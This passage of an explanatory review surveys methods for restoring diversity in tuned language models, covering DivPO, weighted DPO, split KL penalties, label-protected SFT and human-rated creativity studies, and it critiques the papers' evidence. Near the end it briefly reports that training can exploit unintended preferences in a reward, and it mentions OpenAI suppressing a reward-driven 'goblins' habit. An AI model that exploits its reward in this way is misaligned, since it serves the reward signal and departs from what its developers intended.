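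In a second task, the model listed five keywords for a story with a given title. With ρ at 30 percent, DivPO's lists contained 74.6 percent more distinct words than DPO's, and their quality score was 6.4 percent lower. In 16 lists for the title "The Eyes of the World", the DPO model used 31 different words, including "witness" 11 times. The DivPO model used 58, with the same average quality score.

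The 74.6 percent increase in diversity applies to keyword lists, although the paper's summary describes it as an increase in story diversity. When the original Llama turned the lists into one-paragraph stories, those from DivPO's keywords had only 15 percent more distinct words than those from DPO's, with a quality score 2.3 percent lower. Raising ρ to 50 percent increased these differences to 30 percent and 6.7 percent.

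### Giving unusual stories more weight

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, kept ordinary pairs but gave some of them more weight. They measured how far each story was, on average, from the other stories written for the same prompt. They then rescaled these distances so that the most typical story had a weight of 0 and the average weight was 1. In the notation used earlier for DPO, the loss becomes

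$$-\delta_w \log \sigma\left(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\right)$$

where δ_w is the weight of the winning story. A pair with a very unusual winner changes the model a lot, and a pair won by the most typical story changes nothing.

The experiment used real human preferences: the stories came from Reddit's writing forum, and readers' upvotes determined which ones counted as preferred. Researchers trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, then had each model write four stories for each of 1,000 new prompts. The best model, a Llama trained with weights for both content and style, varied its content about as much as the human writers did and its style slightly less. A reward model trained on the upvotes scored its stories only slightly below GPT-4o's.

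Ordinary DPO on the same stories also produced more variety than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek-R1, even when the team told GPT-4o to make each story very different from its earlier ones. Preference tuning on human votes therefore doesn't have to make a model as narrow as the commercial ones. Chung and colleagues suggest that the range of human stories for each prompt may explain the difference. Even with this data, ordinary DPO sometimes reduced variety compared with SFT.

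The team also compared sets of four stories by eye:

| Comparison | Contains the best story | More diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted DPO against GPT-4o | 68% to 24% | 100% to 0% |
| Weighted DPO against ordinary DPO | 50% to 34% | 62% to 26% |

All the differences were significant except the 50 to 34 result. But the judges were five of the paper's authors, and they read summaries instead of the stories. They didn't know which model had written which set, though they could probably often guess when one was GPT-4o. In comparisons with ordinary DPO, they agreed with each other about diversity only slightly more than chance. Asking which set contains the best story also favors varied sets, because it ignores the bad stories.

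Given a prompt that begins "Why are you shaking, my love?" and is addressed to a new king, GPT-4o wrote four stories about new leaders or heirs who doubt themselves. The weighted model wrote about a president who can't bring himself to kill, a couple sheltering from a storm, a child whose family hunts marine spirits, and a young bear prince. Judging by the one-line summaries, two of these have little to do with the prompt, so some of the added variety may come from not following it.

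The method also needs several answers per prompt. When the team used at most four, the quality score fell, probably because the most typical story always has a weight of zero, so the model learns nothing from it when it is the preferred answer. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 brought quality back to the level of ordinary DPO but reduced variety somewhat. In most of these tests, the weighted method produced more variety than DivPO, while DivPO tended to score slightly higher on quality.

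Other teams have tried versions of this idea. *Diverse, not Short* selects pairs of similar length, so that the model doesn't also learn to be brief. Training on only 3,000 pairs made Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 considerably more diverse, and quality either fell slightly or rose. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained for quality and diversity together, using a mathematical tool that favors groups whose members differ, which is close to the group scoring that Jang and colleagues proposed for random numbers. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) works within a single answer, teaching the model where to insert a more creative passage.

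### Splitting the KL penalty

All these methods favor unusual answers. Slocum and colleagues instead changed the part of the objective that they blame for the narrowing. The KL penalty combines two terms. One, the cross-entropy, charges the model for giving answers that the reference model finds unlikely. The other rewards the model for spreading its probability over many answers, which is what entropy measures. Ordinary tuning gives both the same strength, β. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own strength, α, and maximizes

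$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where H(π) is the entropy and H(π, π_ref) the cross-entropy. The optimum is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\alpha} \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha}\right)$$

When α equals β, this is the usual formula. In the earlier example, where 60 percent of raters preferred one of two jokes, a β of 0.1 gave that joke 98 percent of the output. Doubling α to 0.2 while keeping β at 0.1 reduces the joke's share to 88 percent.

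This is like raising the temperature to 2, but for whole answers instead of single tokens. The most probable answer stays the most probable, and more variety doesn't require nonsensical words in the middle of sentences.

Slocum and colleagues trained versions of Mistral 7B Instruct on people's choices between chat replies, changing only the objective, so the results are good evidence that the objective affects variety. They used three measures of quality and three of diversity. In all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, their method gave a better tradeoff than raising the temperature of a DPO model. In six, it also beat every alternative sampling method they tried, including top-p. Quality still fell when they raised α far enough.

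In one example, the models wrote two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. Both DPO stories were about a Dr. Amelia and her father. At a temperature of 1.4, one DPO story turned into fragments of code. With α at twice β, the doctors were Alanna and Emma Hughes, and the relatives were a mother and a sister, but the second story mentions a Brenden without explaining who he is.

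The added variety also helped with difficult math. On the hardest grade-school problems, the new method beat DPO by 10 percent when each had 128 attempts, and it needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where the first idea is usually right. On multiple-choice questions, DPO made the model less well calibrated than the SFT model it started from, but raising the new method's α soon made it better calibrated.

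GX-Chen and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that the optimal policy gives substantial probability to every high-reward answer. They report that this improved diversity and performance with the KL penalty in either direction, and that neither direction worked without the rescaling.

Undoing some of the weight changes also increases diversity. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* restored some layers of tuned models to their weights from before tuning. The diversity of the models' creative writing rose by an average of 42.5 percent, and a model judge's quality score fell by 2.1 percent. Restoring a layer reverses both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, so this test can't separate their effects.

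### Keeping the topics from pretraining

Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 lost most of its variety in stories at SFT, before any preference tuning. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tested a way to prevent that loss. They propose that SFT teaches a model both how to write a good answer and which subjects to write about. Developers want the model to learn the first, but learning the second makes it copy the narrow range of subjects in its examples.

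To separate them, the team added labels such as "DOMAIN: literature" or "ACTION: departure" before each passage of the pretraining text, so the model learned to write labels as well as text. Each SFT example consisted of a prompt, labels and an answer, but the training loss excluded the labels. The model therefore learned how to answer without directly learning to prefer the labels in the examples. In use, it writes its own labels first and then an answer that fits them.

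The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters and tuned them on the SFT data for Tülu 3. To measure variety, they had a language model label each story's genre, location and six other features, then calculated the average entropy of the labels. These are the results for the largest model:

| Version | Story variety |
|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 8.56 |
| Ordinary SFT | 6.88 |
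| SFT with protected labels | 8.30 |
| The same model, without writing labels first | 7.01 |

The method closed about 85 percent of the gap between ordinary SFT and the ordinary base model. Its average accuracy on standard benchmarks was 62.3 percent, compared with 62.4 percent for ordinary SFT. The labels had to be included in pretraining, because adding them only at SFT hardly helped.

Good benchmark results don't guarantee good stories. One story from ordinary SFT features a girl called Alice with "a heart as vast as the ocean". A story from the new method opens with soaring crime and "a sudden, alarming decline in the medical field", which is less familiar but not obviously better. A model judge did rate the new method's stories favorably at comparable levels of variety. All these models are very small by current standards.

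The most useful experiment on cause varied only the examples used to tune 2.5-billion-parameter models. The examples were about 200,000 simple stories covering either 5, 14 or 48 topics. With ordinary SFT, fewer topics in the examples meant fewer topics in the output. Protecting the labels made the output much less sensitive to the examples. This is strong evidence that SFT passes on the narrowness of its data.

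The narrowness of the tuning examples may also explain two results that otherwise seem odd, because a model that learns the examples better also picks up more of their narrowness. More SFT examples made the models' stories less varied. Among released Qwen and Llama models, larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger tuned models wrote less varied ones.

### When a model is too varied

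So far, more variety has counted as an improvement as long as quality held up. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) instead compares models with a human target, so a model can also be too varied.

One way to compare a model's variety with people's is to take the chance that two independent answers to the same question match, and divide the model's figure by the human one. A ratio above 1 means that the model is too narrow. For example, if people split evenly between yes and no, two people agree half the time. If the model says yes 90 percent of the time, two of its answers match 82 percent of the time, so the ratio is 1.64. If instead 90 percent of people say yes and the model says yes only half the time, the ratio is 0.61, and the model is too varied, or over-dispersed.

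The team tested four chat models on three large opinion surveys. They told each model to answer as a person of a certain age, sex, education and so on, then compared its probabilities with the answers of real people in that group. They also had the models write programs for contest problems and compared the programs' structure with that of accepted human solutions. The table shows the median ratios, before fine-tuning unless marked otherwise.

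| Model | General Social Survey | World Values Survey | US election surveys | Programs | Programs after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 | 1.64 | 0.97 |

After SFT on the full set of human survey answers, all twelve survey ratios were between 0.99 and 1.02. The models' answers varied more and also came much closer to the human distribution, including for people whose answers the team had left out of training.

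Fine-tuning therefore corrected both too little variety and too much, but the evidence that models had too much is weaker. The only clear cases are the programs written by the two Qwen models. Before fine-tuning, only 43 percent of the smaller model's programs and 13.5 percent of the larger one's were valid Python, and the comparison left out the rest. The human programs all solved the problem, but the models' programs only had to be valid code, so some of their extra variety may have come from programs that didn't work.

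The theory explains why SFT can correct either error. Let C(p) be the chance that two human answers match, and C(q) the same for the model. Then

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

SFT reduces the KL divergence on the right-hand side of the bound. As the model's distribution approaches that of its training answers, its variety has to approach theirs. The bound is much less useful for long texts, because the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 300-token story has a divergence of 3 and the bound is 1.7, which rules nothing out because the difference can never exceed 1.

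SFT on a small dataset can move a model further from the human level. Qwen3.5 2B started almost exactly at the human level on the General Social Survey, but small training sets raised its ratio to as much as 2.22 before larger ones brought it back. Beyond about 3,000 examples, every model stayed within 10 percent of the human level on every survey. Skobelev and colleagues show that random variation between training runs always raises the expected ratio, whereas systematic error can raise or lower it.

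SFT moves the variety of a model's output toward that of its training examples, so tuning doesn't inherently reduce variety. Springer and colleagues found that more examples of ordinary chat reduced it, and Skobelev and colleagues found that enough survey data restored it. Ordinary chat data usually gives one polished answer to each prompt, while the survey data contains many people's answers to the same question.

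This doesn't rule out the tuning that companies normally do as a cause of the narrowness. All four models had already been through it, and three of them gave too narrow a range of answers on every survey. The experiments also tested only SFT. Skobelev and colleagues point out that in preference tuning, part of the gap can come from the objective itself, and more data wouldn't remove it. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that changing the objective would remove that part.

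### Human judges and company models

Except for the small test by Chung and colleagues, these retraining experiments relied on automatic scores or model judges. The best evidence from human judges comes from a method that changes the weights without retraining. *CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared the weights that mattered most for prompts like "Surprise me" with those that mattered most for prompts like "Be precise", then scaled up the ones that mattered only for the creative prompts.

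In one study, 720 people rated the answers of six models, before and after their tuning was changed, on two creative tasks, one of which was to think of new uses for everyday objects. Originality rose by an average of 0.36 standard deviations and surprise by 0.43, but the suggested uses became less useful. One of the changed models' top-rated ideas was to turn a book into a giant marimba. The raters judged answers one at a time, so their ratings don't show whether a whole set of answers was more varied.

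Automatic scores can also miss some of the narrowing, such as the similar emotional arcs and story openings that *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training exploits unintended preferences in the reward.

Lanchantin's team worked at Meta and several of Springer's coauthors worked at Apple, but their papers describe experiments with small open models, not the tuning of commercial chatbots. OpenAI changed its tuning when it removed the reward behind the goblins, but only to suppress that one habit, not to increase variety in general. DivPO would be among the easiest of these methods to adopt, since a developer who already uses DPO only has to choose the pairs differently. Protecting the labels would require a new pretraining run.
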